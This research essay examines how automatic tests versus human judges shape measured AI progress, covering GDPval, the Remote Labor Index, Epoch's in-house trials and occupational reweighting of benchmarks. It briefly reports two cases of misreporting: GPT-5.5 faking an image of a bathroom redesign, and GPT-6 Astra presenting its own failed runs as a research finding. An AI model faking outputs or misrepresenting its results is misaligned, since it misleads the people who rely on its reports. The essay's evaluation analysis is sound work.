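However, the error rates don't stay fixed. If the tests always rejected 24% of correct solutions, no model could score above 76%, but the best has reached 80.3%. Datacurve's small sample or its judge may explain some of this gap, but newer models may also be better at guessing or remembering what the tests demand. Suppose a model really solves 70% of the tasks and *r* falls from 24% to 10%. Its score rises by about 10 points even though its programming hasn't improved. Faulty tests can therefore make progress look slower or faster than it is.

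### How many dates a difference in pace needs

Together, these studies show that tests gave models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 much higher scores than maintainers did, on software issues from a few well-run projects. They do not establish that the two scores rise at different rates. In its 2025 comparison, METR suggested that skill at softer goals, such as good documentation, might be lagging behind other skills but improving as fast. In the two-skill model, that would be a constant distance between *K* and *H*.

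Two models released at different dates are the minimum for measuring a change in the gap, but with only two, an oddity in either would look like a trend. The precision of a longer series depends on how noisy each measurement is and how widely the dates are spread:

standard error of the change per year = σ / √Σ(*t*ᵢ − *t̄*)²

Here *σ* is the typical error in the gap measured for one model, *t*ᵢ is a model's release date in years, and *t̄* is the average date. For METR's five models, the sum under the root is about 1, so METR's standard error of 5.5 points a year implies a *σ* of about 5.5 points. The table uses this to estimate how many models a study would need with one model from each quarter. It assumes that the study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, which requires the difference to be about 2.8 times its standard error. The larger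 value of *σ* allows for variation from models that do unusually well or badly with one grader, which METR's error estimate leaves out.

| Real difference in pace | *σ* | Models needed | Time between first and last release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 points a year | 5.5 points | 8 | 21 months |
| 9.6 points a year | 8 points | 11 | 30 months |
| 5 points a year | 5.5 points | 13 | 3 years |
| 5 points a year | 8 points | 16 | 3 years 9 months |

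METR would therefore have needed about eight to eleven models to confirm the difference it saw, and thirteen or more to detect a difference half as large. Researchers could add older models now, if the companies still offer them. The same maintainers should judge all the fixes, since METR expects that projects' standards may change as AI writes more of their code.

Grading more issues per model would also help. Four times as many would roughly halve the part of *σ* that comes from the small number of issues. But METR had maintainers for only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and each extra issue takes more of their time.

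The acceleration of 2024 is harder to test. Ho and colleagues date its start to April, but the oldest model in METR's study came out that June. A study of whether acceptance by maintainers also sped up would need a series like those in the table on each side of the change, and the earlier models would probably produce few working fixes for the maintainers to judge.

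## Progress on work that is hard to grade

METR's comparisons of tests with reviewers cover five models and one trade. In two larger projects, people judge many kinds of work, and both projects have scores for models from several dates. OpenAI built GDPval from the work of salaried professionals. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from freelance projects.

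### GDPval

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used national statistics to decide what to test. They chose the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each. An occupation counted as mostly digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its O*NET tasks as digital, with important and frequent tasks weighted more heavily.

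People with an average of 14 years' experience in the resulting 44 occupations then turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished product. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

The published scores come from 220 of the tasks. OpenAI ran each model three times per task, and three experts blindly compared each result with the human product. The blinding was imperfect, since OpenAI's models overused em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Experts agreed 71% of the time. Each comparison took over an hour, so nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks come to about 2,000 hours per model, roughly a working year.

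GPT-4o, released in May 2024, won 12.5% of its comparisons. Of the models released in April 2025, o4-mini won 29.1% and o3 won 35.2%. GPT-5, released that August, won 39.0%. The best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose work the experts rated as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. When other experts reread GPT-5's losing entries, they most often rated them "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic".

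Patwardhan and colleagues also tested vaguer prompts, cut to 42% of their original length by leaving out hints such as where in the files to find a figure. GPT-5 did worse on these because it struggled to work out the missing context. GDPval's ordinary prompts supply that context, so the model doesn't have to work it out.

### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of a past project. The final set has 240 projects, most of them from these freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and audio. Each includes the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's product. The projects took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours.

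In the Remote Labor Index, three people compare each piece of AI work with a human's version. Each judges whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good, and the majority decides. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. Each judgment takes 11.4 minutes on average, so grading one model takes about 140 hours, a small fraction of the time GDPval needs.

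The reported agreement rate between judges was 94.4%, compared with 71% for GDPval. But nearly every project failed, which makes agreement easy. Two judges who each passed 3% of the projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

The best score has risen very quickly.

| Ranking | Best agent | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
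| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| 10 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November one from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). The second-best model in November, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 21.3%, about half of Fable 5.2's share.

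Better models account for only part of the rise. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety also gave the agents more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. Running an old model such as Opus 4.6 in the new set-up would show how much of the gain came from the set-up, but the July results include only new models.

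The center also tested whether a language-model agent could replace the human judges. It adjusted the automatic judge until its pass rate on four earlier models matched the human judges' 3.3%. On Claude Opus 4.8, the human judges passed 8.3% of the projects and the automatic judge passed 18.8%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 6.3% and 17.9%. The automatic judge ranked the models well but overstated the improvement, partly because it had the same weaknesses as the agents it was marking. For example, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, which a judge could catch only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the design.

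### Pace on a common scale

Percentages are a poor scale for comparing pace, because gains from 2% to 4% and from 50% to 52% are both two points. Log-odds, defined as ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a score *p*, rise by 0.71 for the first gain and 0.08 for the second. They also fit the ECI's S-curve, where each index point raises a benchmark's log-odds by α, the benchmark's slope. When the index gains 15 points a year, log-odds should rise by about 1.2 a year on WeirdML (α = 0.08) and 3.2 on ARC-AGI (α = 0.21).

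| Series | Earlier score | Later score | Gain in log-odds | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, OpenAI's models | 12.5% (May 2024) | 39.0% (August 2025) | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| RLI, best agent | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) | 3.3 | 3.2 |

GDPval has progressed at about the same pace as WeirdML, and RLI at about the same pace as ARC-AGI. Programs grade both WeirdML and ARC-AGI, so these figures give no sign that judged scores rise unusually slowly.

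The figures are rough, though. The RLI gain starts from about six completed projects, and the uncertainty from such small counts alone puts its pace anywhere between 2.4 and 4.0 a year. That range also leaves out the change of set-up. Disagreement among GDPval's experts probably flattens its curve. If each expert picked the truly better product about 82% of the time, two of them would agree 71% of the time, and a model whose work was always better would win only 82% of its comparisons. (GPT-4o's 12.5% is below the 18% that a model with consistently worse work should get, so experts probably make fewer mistakes when the difference is obvious.)

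Under the two-skill model, these same scores could also arise if skill at hard-to-grade work had always risen half as fast as checkable skill. A change over time in how much a judged score rises for each ECI point would be better evidence. The table lists three of the models that have published scores on both measures.

| Model | RLI | RLI in log-odds | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | −4.06 | 150 |
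| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | −1.52 | 164 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | −1.34 | 166 |

Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the log-odds of the RLI score rose by 0.17 per index point. A straight line through these two models predicts a score of 16% for Fable 5.1, close to its actual score. But GPT-5 completed only about four projects, and it ran in the older set-up, which probably makes the slope too steep.

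Fable 5.2 may have broken this pattern. Its RLI score rose by 1.17 in log-odds over Fable 5.1's, which at the old rate corresponds to about seven ECI points, or half a year of progress on the index. If Fable 5.2's ECI turns out to be about 171, RLI will have kept its old relation to the index. If it is only 167, progress on judged work will have sped up more than progress on the index. Either result would be evidence against the concern that program-scored benchmarks hide a growing gap, at least for freelance projects of this kind.

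The Welingelichte Kringen article quotes the Center for AI Safety as saying that the RLI score doubles every three months. This is correct, since going from 2.5% to 41.3% takes four doublings, and the score did so in little more than a year. But scores on almost any benchmark grow exponentially while they are near zero. A score whose log-odds rise by 3 a year doubles about every three months at first, then grows more slowly as it approaches 50%. This doubling time therefore shouldn't be compared with that of METR's horizons, which have no ceiling.

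Neither series can be used to test the acceleration of 2024, because RLI has no scores for models that predate reasoning models and GDPval has only one, for GPT-4o, which is not enough to establish the earlier trend. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the improvement in OpenAI's models as roughly linear, but with so few dates it would be hard to tell a linear trend from one whose slope changed.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, tested whether AI improves in sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks or gradually across many. Experienced workers provided over 60,000 evaluations of AI work on more than 6,000 text tasks derived from O*NET, and the results showed mostly gradual, broad improvement. That favours a fairly high *τ*, the share of a speed-up in checkable skill that carries over to other work. But the researchers chose tasks that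 a language model could plausibly do in text, and they call the findings preliminary.

The newest comparisons are hard to use. GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal successor to GDPval, has longer projects in consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. The size of that gain depends on the starting score: it is 0.25 in log-odds from a base of 50% and 0.45 from a base of 80%. In results from the same launch, the new model scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor on *Agents' Last Exam*, on a measure that gives partial credit. OpenAI also claimed a lead of 5.5 points over Fable 5.2, but Fable's score covers only 113 of the 122 tasks.

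### Beside time horizons

RLI records how long each project took a freelancer, so the Center for AI Safety tried to compute time horizons from it. The method failed because the agents' success rate did not fall as projects got longer. Models could finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it, which a skilled person does quickly.

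Kwa, of METR, mentions a similar puzzle in SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs. OpenAI found no relation between what a job paid and how often a model succeeded at it, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why. GDPval results are closer to what METR's method assumes, with win rates highest on tasks under two hours and declining steadily on longer ones.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks. The median RLI project took a person 11.5 hours, so if the horizon carried over to freelance work, Opus 4.6 should have completed about half of the projects. It completed 4.2%, and nine months later Fable 5.2 still completed slightly less than half. By this crude measure, AI performance on freelance projects is at least nine months behind its performance on METR's software tasks.

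I would not put much weight on the nine months.

METR's estimates are very uncertain at this length. The 95% interval for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Opus 4.6 worked on RLI without the set-up that helped later models. Success on RLI doesn't depend on task length, so "half of all 12-hour tasks" has no clear meaning there.

### Weak skills that programs can grade

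Software and freelance design differ in more than how easy they are to grade, and METR's comparison across fields shows how much the other differences can matter. Time horizons for software and for visual computer use, such as clicking through a graphical program, differ by a factor of 40 to 100. Kwa reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but he puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

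A factor of 40 to 100 is between five and seven doublings. If horizons double every seven months, as they did on average from 2019 to early 2025, visual computer use is three to four years behind software. If they grow about tenfold a year, as they have more recently, it is 19 to 24 months behind. Both estimates assume that horizons for computer use grow as fast as horizons for software. Kwa gives the gap at only one date, which is not enough to tell whether it is closing.

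Gradability can't explain this gap, which comes partly from AI systems' poor perception. An index made up mostly of text tasks would overstate the general level of AI even if every task had an automatic grader.

Perception also complicates the RLI results, because many agents failed when they could not look at their own work and notice what was wrong with it, especially in architecture, games and web development. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults in the agents' 2025 work and found poor quality in 45.6% of the products, incomplete or malformed work in 35.7%, corrupted files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. One product could have several faults. A person has to judge poor quality, but a program could have caught many of the other faults. In one typical failure, a video lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

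So RLI's very low scores in 2025 did not measure skill at hard-to-grade work alone. Much of the later rise could come from agents learning to open files, look at the result and fix obvious faults. Publishing the same breakdown for the 2026 models would test this explanation. A fall in the share of corrupted and incomplete products, with the share of poor-quality ones unchanged, would support it.

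Knowing that a task is hard to grade tells us little about how well AI can do it. GPT-5 won 39.0% of its comparisons on GDPval but matched the freelancer on 1.7% of RLI projects, although people judged its work against a professional's on both benchmarks. GDPval's tasks mostly call for documents, spreadsheets and slides, while RLI's often call for a building model or an animation.

### Strong skills that programs can't grade

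Some of the agents' best results are in work that no program can score well. On RLI in 2025, their few successes were mostly in creative work. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the backing track, and designed logos and advertisements as good as the freelancers'. They also did well at writing reports. Welingelichte Kringen lists the same strengths for the 2026 models and says that programming projects still often fail.

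Gradability alone would suggest the opposite, since whether a logo is good is a matter of taste, while a program can largely test whether a web application works. The difference probably comes from the training data and the size of the job. Image generators have learned from enormous numbers of pictures, and a logo is one picture, while a working application has many parts that must fit together.

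On GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 beat GPT-5 overall because of its formatting and slide layout, which are matters of judgment, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. A benchmark that checked only the figures in a spreadsheet would have ranked GPT-5 first. An index restricted to checkable tasks can therefore understate or overstate a model's ability, and the direction may differ between models.

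### Judged work is selected too

GDPval and RLI widen the range of tested work, but their builders had to leave out work they could not grade or package. For RLI, Mazeika and colleagues started with Upwork's 64 categories and removed those that need physical labour, take time to show results (such as improving a website's position in search results), or produce work that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser. This left 43 categories, and the final projects cover 23. They also excluded tutoring, which needs contact with the client, and project management, which needs a team.

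The categories they removed included back-end development, the part of a website that users never see. Automatic tests can check much of it, but there is little for a person to look at. The work that is convenient for judges to grade overlaps only partly with the work that is convenient to grade automatically.

Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that need extensive unwritten knowledge, private personal data, specialised company software or communication between people. Terzolo, Yi and colleagues, in *Towards Real-World Evaluation of Agentic Work in Freelance Marketplaces*, kept only fixed-price jobs with a single milestone and used an AI agent to screen out jobs that looked infeasible. The remaining jobs paid between $35 and $250 on average. A feasibility check is sensible for a benchmark, but it raises scores by removing some of the work that AI systems are worst at.

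Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, RLI and a similar benchmark, APEX-Agents, for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness. But the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even very high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole job.

Benchmark builders also disagree about which work should count. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, and it leaves out government and real estate. This selection is reasonable for comparing expensive models, but it would again bias a measure of overall AI progress because it favors the fields where progress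 is likely to be greatest.

To get closer to an actual job, Epoch tested models on its own employees' work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, scored the results with the criteria they would apply to a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if an employee had submitted it.

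The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily. The comparison between the two kinds of work is some of the most direct evidence that AI performs at a lower level on hard-to-grade work, since the same employees judged both. But it comes from one small organisation, and the open-ended tasks may have been more difficult.

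A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that all six models, newer and older, fell short of Epoch's standard for employees, including the two at the top of the ECI. When every model fails, pass/fail results can't show whether models are getting closer to the standard, so the criterion scores will be more useful for measuring the pace of progress.

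Those scores also have a selection problem. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the average will stay low however fast the models improve. For example, a model that scores 100% on one task and 60% on each of four others averages 68%, but its average falls to 60% when Epoch removes the mastered task. To measure a trend across these reports, Epoch would have to keep the mastered tasks in the average or rescore every older model on the new set.

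## Reweighting benchmarks by occupational tasks

Nearly half of the examples in AI agent benchmarks come from programming and mathematics, and very few come from management. Opinion pollsters have a similar problem when too many retired people answer the phone. They give each retired person's answer less weight and each young person's answer more, so that every age group counts according to its share of the population. Researchers can apply this method, called post-stratification, to benchmarks by sorting tasks into kinds of work.

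### How the weights work

A researcher finds an AI system's average score in each category of work, then combines the averages in proportion to each category's share of all work:

reweighted score = *W*₁*S*₁ + *W*₂*S*₂ + … + *W*ₖ*S*ₖ

Here *S* is the average score on a category's tests and *W* is the category's share of work. The shares add up to 1. The table gives an invented example with two categories.

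| Category | Share of tests | Share of work | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 80% |
| B | 10% | 70% | 40% |

The raw mean is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76%. The reweighted mean is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 40 = 52%.

The correction makes the result less precise, because most of it now depends on a few tests. If there are 1,000 tests, each of the 900 in A gets a weight of 0.3/0.9, or one third, and each of the 100 in B gets a weight of 0.7/0.1, or 7. A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish estimates how many equally weighted tests would carry the same information:

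effective number of tests = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 5,000, so the weighted score is as precise as an unweighted average of 200 tests (1,000²/5,000). If the tests are independent and scored pass or fail, weighting increases the margin of error from about ±3 percentage points to about ±7. Adding 300 tests to B would halve the margin, while tripling the number of tests in A would barely reduce it.

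### Employment or wages

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes how many people work in each occupation and what they earn. It uses the same occupation codes as O*NET, so researchers can join the two datasets. Wang and colleagues did this in their study of agent benchmarks to calculate total employment and total pay in each job family, estimating pay by multiplying each occupation's employment by its median salary. Many occupations use the same skills, so to weight a skill they multiplied each occupation's employment by O*NET's rating of how important the skill is in that job. They warn that the result approximates a skill's relative importance and does not count the people who use it.

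A score weighted by employment measures how well AI does the work of an average worker, and one weighted by wages measures how well it does an average dollar's worth of paid work. If workers in category A earn twice as much as those in B, switching to wage weights raises A's share from 30% to 46% and the reweighted score from 52% to 58%. Software developers are well paid, so wage weights would undo part of the correction for benchmarks having too many programming tasks. Both kinds of weights leave out unpaid work, such as caring for a relative.

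*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon et al., 2026) applies occupational weights to GDPval's 220 public tasks, five for each of 44 occupations, to estimate how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy. It weights each of GDPval's nine sectors by its share of GDP, then divides that weight among the sector's tested occupations by employment. It doesn't weight by total wages, which would count wages twice because the paper already values each successful output at an expert's time multiplied by the median wage. Weighting an index of success rates by total wages wouldn't cause this double counting.

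The method gives a whole sector's weight to the few occupations tested in it, which produces some odd results. The tested occupations in arts, design and media employ 380,000 people and get 7.1% of the weight, while the tested healthcare practitioner occupations employ 3.9 million and get 6.1%. Each of these arts workers therefore counts about 12 times as much as each of the healthcare workers.

The choice of weights makes little difference to the overall score, however. Zeinali and colleagues had a language model compare the work of GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, with an expert's. Based on their category results, GLM 5.2 wins or ties about 57% of the time if every task counts equally, 58% with their GDP weights, and 56% with employment weights. GDPval was designed with tasks spread across occupations, so reweighting had little to correct. With Zeinali and colleagues' category weights, the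 220 tasks provide about as much information as 200 equally weighted tasks.

Weighting the tasks that Wang and colleagues collected by employment would be far more drastic. Each management example would count between 27 and 68 times as much as each programming example, depending on which count of management examples is right. A few badly chosen management tasks could then move the index.

### Categories without tests

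Post-stratification needs at least one test in every category, and ten of the 23 job families have none. A researcher could leave out the empty categories and rescale the other shares to add up to 1, but the result would describe only the work that benchmarks already cover. Merging an empty category with a similar one keeps all the work in the total, but assumes that AI does equally well at both. If motivating subordinates were merged with scheduling staff, for example, scores on scheduling would be used for both.

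Broad categories hide this problem. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) matches each of the 615 questions in *BusinessCaseBench*, drawn from 238 business-school cases, to O*NET activities at three levels of detail. The table compares the questions' coverage with the number of activities in O*NET.

| Level of detail | Activities in O*NET | Activities with a question | Share |
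|---|---|---|---|
| General | 41 | 24 | 59% |
| Intermediate | 332 | 55 | 17% |
| Detailed | 2,087 | 108 | 5% |

Only 29 of the intermediate activities have three or more questions. The benchmark seems to cover most work when work is divided into 41 categories, but almost none when it is divided into 2,087. Broad categories are easier to fill with questions, but the tasks inside them are less alike, so the tested tasks are less likely to represent the rest.

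A category's tests can also have little to do with the work it describes. Hudson lists 21 benchmarks under "Assisting and Caring for Others", including several versions of MMLU, a general knowledge test, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. "Developing Objectives and Strategies" has two, including the bar exam for lawyers. If an index weighted these categories by their full share of employment, it would use quiz scores to measure nursing and childcare. Hudson built the list to help a bank choose benchmarks, so the problem would come from reusing such lists as weights.

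Deciding what counts as coverage is also difficult. *Working with AI* (2025) matched conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot to O*NET activities. If an activity must account for 1% of the conversations to count as covered, almost no workers have half of their work covered. If the threshold is 0.01%, almost all of them do.

Researchers could fill the gaps by writing tests directly from O*NET. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) used the language model Kimi-k2.5 to write almost 5,000 workplace scenarios from O*NET task descriptions, then tested the same model on them while it also simulated the software tools and the user. This costs little, but a model that misunderstands a job will write the wrong tests for it. The study also covered only nine occupations, chosen because they appeared often in chat data and had enough matching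 software tools. The occupations that most need tests would probably fail both criteria.

### Untested tasks within a category

The tested tasks in a category also have to represent the untested ones. Suppose that half of the work in category B is checkable and that all of B's tests come from that half. The system scores 40% on the checkable half and would score 20% on the other. Its true score on B is then 30%, and its true score on all work is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 30 = 45%. Reweighting lowered the estimate from 76% to 52%, but it can't remove the remaining 7-point overestimate, which comes from work that nobody tested.

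Reweighting can even make the measured pace of progress less accurate. Suppose a year later the system scores 90% on A, 55% on the checkable half of B and 25% on the other half.

| Measure | First year | Second year | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mean | 76% | 86.5% | 10.5 points |
| Reweighted mean | 52% | 65.5% | 13.5 points |
| All work, tested or not | 45% | 55% | 10 points |

The reweighted mean is much closer to the true level in both years, but it overstates the pace of progress by more than a third. The raw mean gets the pace nearly right by luck. It gives too much weight to A, where scores rose by 10 points, and too little to both halves of B, where they rose by 15 points in one half and 5 in the other.

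Balancing an index across job families does not balance it between checkable and uncheckable work. If programs grade the tests in every job family, an index with perfect occupational weights still consists entirely of checkable work. In the two-skill model, *w* stays at 1, so the index would overstate the 2024 speed-up about as much as before, unless checkable work happened to speed up less in the job families that gained weight.

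A few studies check whether their tasks represent the rest of a category. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) starts from O*NET's 18,796 task descriptions and selects the 2,131 that involve using a computer. For each kind of skill, it then calculates what share of the people who use that skill have jobs whose tasks are represented. This shows how widely the tests apply, but not whether the tested part of a job is easier to grade than the rest.

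In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, workers accepted 69.0% of AI outputs for installation, maintenance and repair jobs without edits, across all models. This was the highest rate of any job family, and legal work had the lowest, at 49.8%. The survey included only tasks with a substantial text component, and a mechanic's paperwork is probably fairly simple. An index that gave the 69.0% the full weight of mechanics' jobs would credit AI with most of an occupation that is mainly physical.

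Sorting tasks by gradability as well as job family would deal with this directly. Legal work, for example, would have one category for checkable tasks and another for judged ones. Tomei and Klein Teeselink scored how far a program could verify the result of each O*NET task, which gives rough shares for the two categories. Most of the judged categories would be empty, though, until somebody wrote tests for them.

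### Problems with the list of tasks

Researchers usually have a language model match tests or conversations to O*NET, and some of its choices are strange. Somerstep and colleagues matched about 790,000 work-related ChatGPT conversations to O*NET tasks and found a surprisingly large share in protective services, the job family of police officers and firefighters. They attribute this to translation, which their mapping places in that family.

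A small error rate can distort a category with few examples. Wang and colleagues counted 8,622 programming and mathematics examples and, by the lower count, about 270 management examples. If the language model mislabelled only 1% of the programming and mathematics examples as management, they would make up about a third of the management category, and reweighting would multiply these errors along with the correct labels. Human checkers accepted about nine in ten of the labels, which is good enough to show that programming dominates, but perhaps not to put 16% of an index on such a small category. The obvious remedy would be for someone to read all 270 management examples, which would take a few days.

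Post-stratification also requires each test to belong to one category, but work rarely fits into just one. In Wang and colleagues' data, 77.1% of the examples belong to more than one job family. Patel and colleagues warn that O*NET's activities overlap and are partly redundant, and they treat their own mapping as only indicative. A researcher can split a test's weight among its categories, but a task that is mostly accounting with a little programming would need an unequal split, and the labels don't give the proportions.

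The weights inside each occupation matter much less. *Working with AI* counts a task rated 5 for importance eight times as much as one rated 2, before allowing for how many workers do it. Tomei and Klein Teeselink calculated average scores for each occupation with and without O*NET's importance ratings, and the two sets had a correlation of 0.9995.

An outdated task list also seems to do little harm to rankings. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) used a language model to rate how well AI could do each task in O*NET's November 2021 version and in a later one. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.998. But the scores could agree this closely even if both lists omitted the same new work, such as checking what an AI system has written.

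The bigger problem with dates is that automation changes the weights. If companies automate a task, fewer people do it, so employment weights updated every year would count it less and less. An AI system that took over all of payroll would get credit for it at first, then lose that credit as the payroll clerks left. Zeinali and colleagues recommend recomputing their results as work changes, which makes sense for estimating current value, but a measure of progress over several years needs fixed weights from one base year.

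Anyone building an index must first decide how to count physical work. *Working with AI* used GPT-5 to identify tasks that require touching or moving people or objects, and two human annotators largely agreed with its labels. It gave AI no credit for these tasks but still counted them in the total. If 40% of all work were physical and an index followed the same rule, a score of 52% on the remaining work would become 31%, and the yearly gain would shrink by the same proportion. An index that left out physical work altogether would report 52% and a larger yearly gain.

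A weighted average also treats a job as a sum of separate tasks, although much of the value of work comes from coordinating them. When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor signs the discharge, a pharmacist prepares the medicines and a social worker arranges care at home. Even if all three do their own part well, the patient can still go home without medicine because nobody noticed that the pharmacy had closed. Suppose coordination makes up 10% of the tasks and AI scores 30% on it, against 90% on everything else. The weighted average is 84%, but if every discharge needs the coordination to succeed, at most 30% of discharges can go well.

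Scores on *BusinessCaseBench* depend heavily on whether answers get partial credit. GPT-5.4's answers met 87.2% of the instructors' criteria on average, but only 47.6% of its answers met all of them. Patel and colleagues point out that requiring answers to meet every criterion may be unreasonable for open-ended questions, so the useful figure probably lies between the two.

### What exposure scores show

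Economists have faced these choices for longer than benchmark builders because they use O*NET to estimate which workers are exposed to AI. A task counts as exposed if AI could help someone do it in half the time at the same quality. Exposure scores are ratings rather than test results, but researchers combine them into totals in much the same way.

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, tested how much counts of exposed workers depend on the method. They had seven language models rate O*NET's 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks, and compared the results with a widely used set of GPT-4 ratings from 2023. The 2023 ratings gave half credit to tasks that a language model can speed up only with additional software, such as a link to a company's own records, or with the ability to interpret images. Mouchel and colleagues varied this credit from none to full and counted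 the American workers in occupations that scored above 0.5.

| Credit for tasks that need more software or vision | 2023 ratings | New ratings, plain average | New ratings, fitted to use of Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

All nine figures use the same employment data, yet they differ by a factor of more than 13. Those data can't determine how much credit to give a speed-up that depends on software nobody has built yet. More workers count as exposed under the new ratings than under the old ones if tasks with such speed-ups get no credit, but fewer do if those tasks get full credit.

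The last column also depends on how Mouchel and colleagues combined the seven models' ratings. They fitted the ratings to records of what people use Claude for, which put about half of the weight on the most cautious model. The best-paid fifth of workers had 2.8 times the exposure of the worst-paid fifth in the 2023 ratings, and 4.9 times in the fitted version. Claude's users do mostly knowledge work, so the fit lowered the scores of jobs they don't do, whether or not AI could help with them. An index of AI progress weighted by what customers use AI for would have a similar bias, since people use AI most where it already works.

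Benchmark scores also depend on the pass mark. Workers in Mertens and colleagues' survey rated 60.0% of AI outputs at least minimally sufficient, 49.7% at least as good as an average worker's, and 27.0% better than that. Raising the pass mark from the lowest standard to the highest lowers the score by 33 points, while the choice of weights changed GLM 5.2's score on GDPval by about 2 points. Anyone publishing a reweighted index should probably give the pass mark at least as much attention as the weights.

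### Weighting by ability

Some researchers describe tasks by the abilities they require instead of the occupations they belong to. This could help estimate performance in categories that have no benchmarks. If leadership problems and difficult negotiations need similar abilities, results on negotiations are some evidence of how a model would do on untested leadership problems.

*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) converts published results on benchmarks such as MMLU and SWE-bench into scores for the 52 abilities that O*NET rates in every occupation. An occupation's score is the average of these ability scores, weighted by each ability's importance in the job. The method then raises the scores of tasks that closely resemble AI benchmarks, such as data entry, and lowers those of tasks that involve physical work or dealing with people. This adjustment may well reflect where AI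 is strong today, but it can't be used to test for gradability selection because it assumes that AI does better on work that resembles benchmarks.

The general scales that Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2025 rely more on test results. A language model rates each benchmark question's demands on 18 scales, which cover several kinds of knowledge and abilities such as reasoning and understanding other people's minds. The tested model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Researchers can then use its abilities to predict its performance on any new task whose demands have been rated.

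To use the scales for reweighting, a researcher would rate the demands of every O*NET task, predict the success rate on each, and average the predictions by employment or wages. The tested tasks would then have to represent only tasks with the same demands, rather than everything else in their job family. For example, a supplier negotiation might need moderate reasoning but a very good understanding of the other side. A programming benchmark can show whether a model reasons well enough for this, but not whether it understands people well enough. If no benchmark has questions that demand that much understanding, the predicted success rate is a guess.

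O*NET's task descriptions are also too short to rate reliably. "Confer with clients" could mean confirming an appointment or telling a family that their business has failed. And if hard-to-grade work depends on something the 18 scales leave out, such as earning a colleague's trust over several months, the method would predict success on many tasks the model would fail. Ability scales make better use of existing tests, and are probably the better method where benchmarks include few tasks from a job family but test the abilities it needs, though hard-to-grade work still needs to be tested directly.

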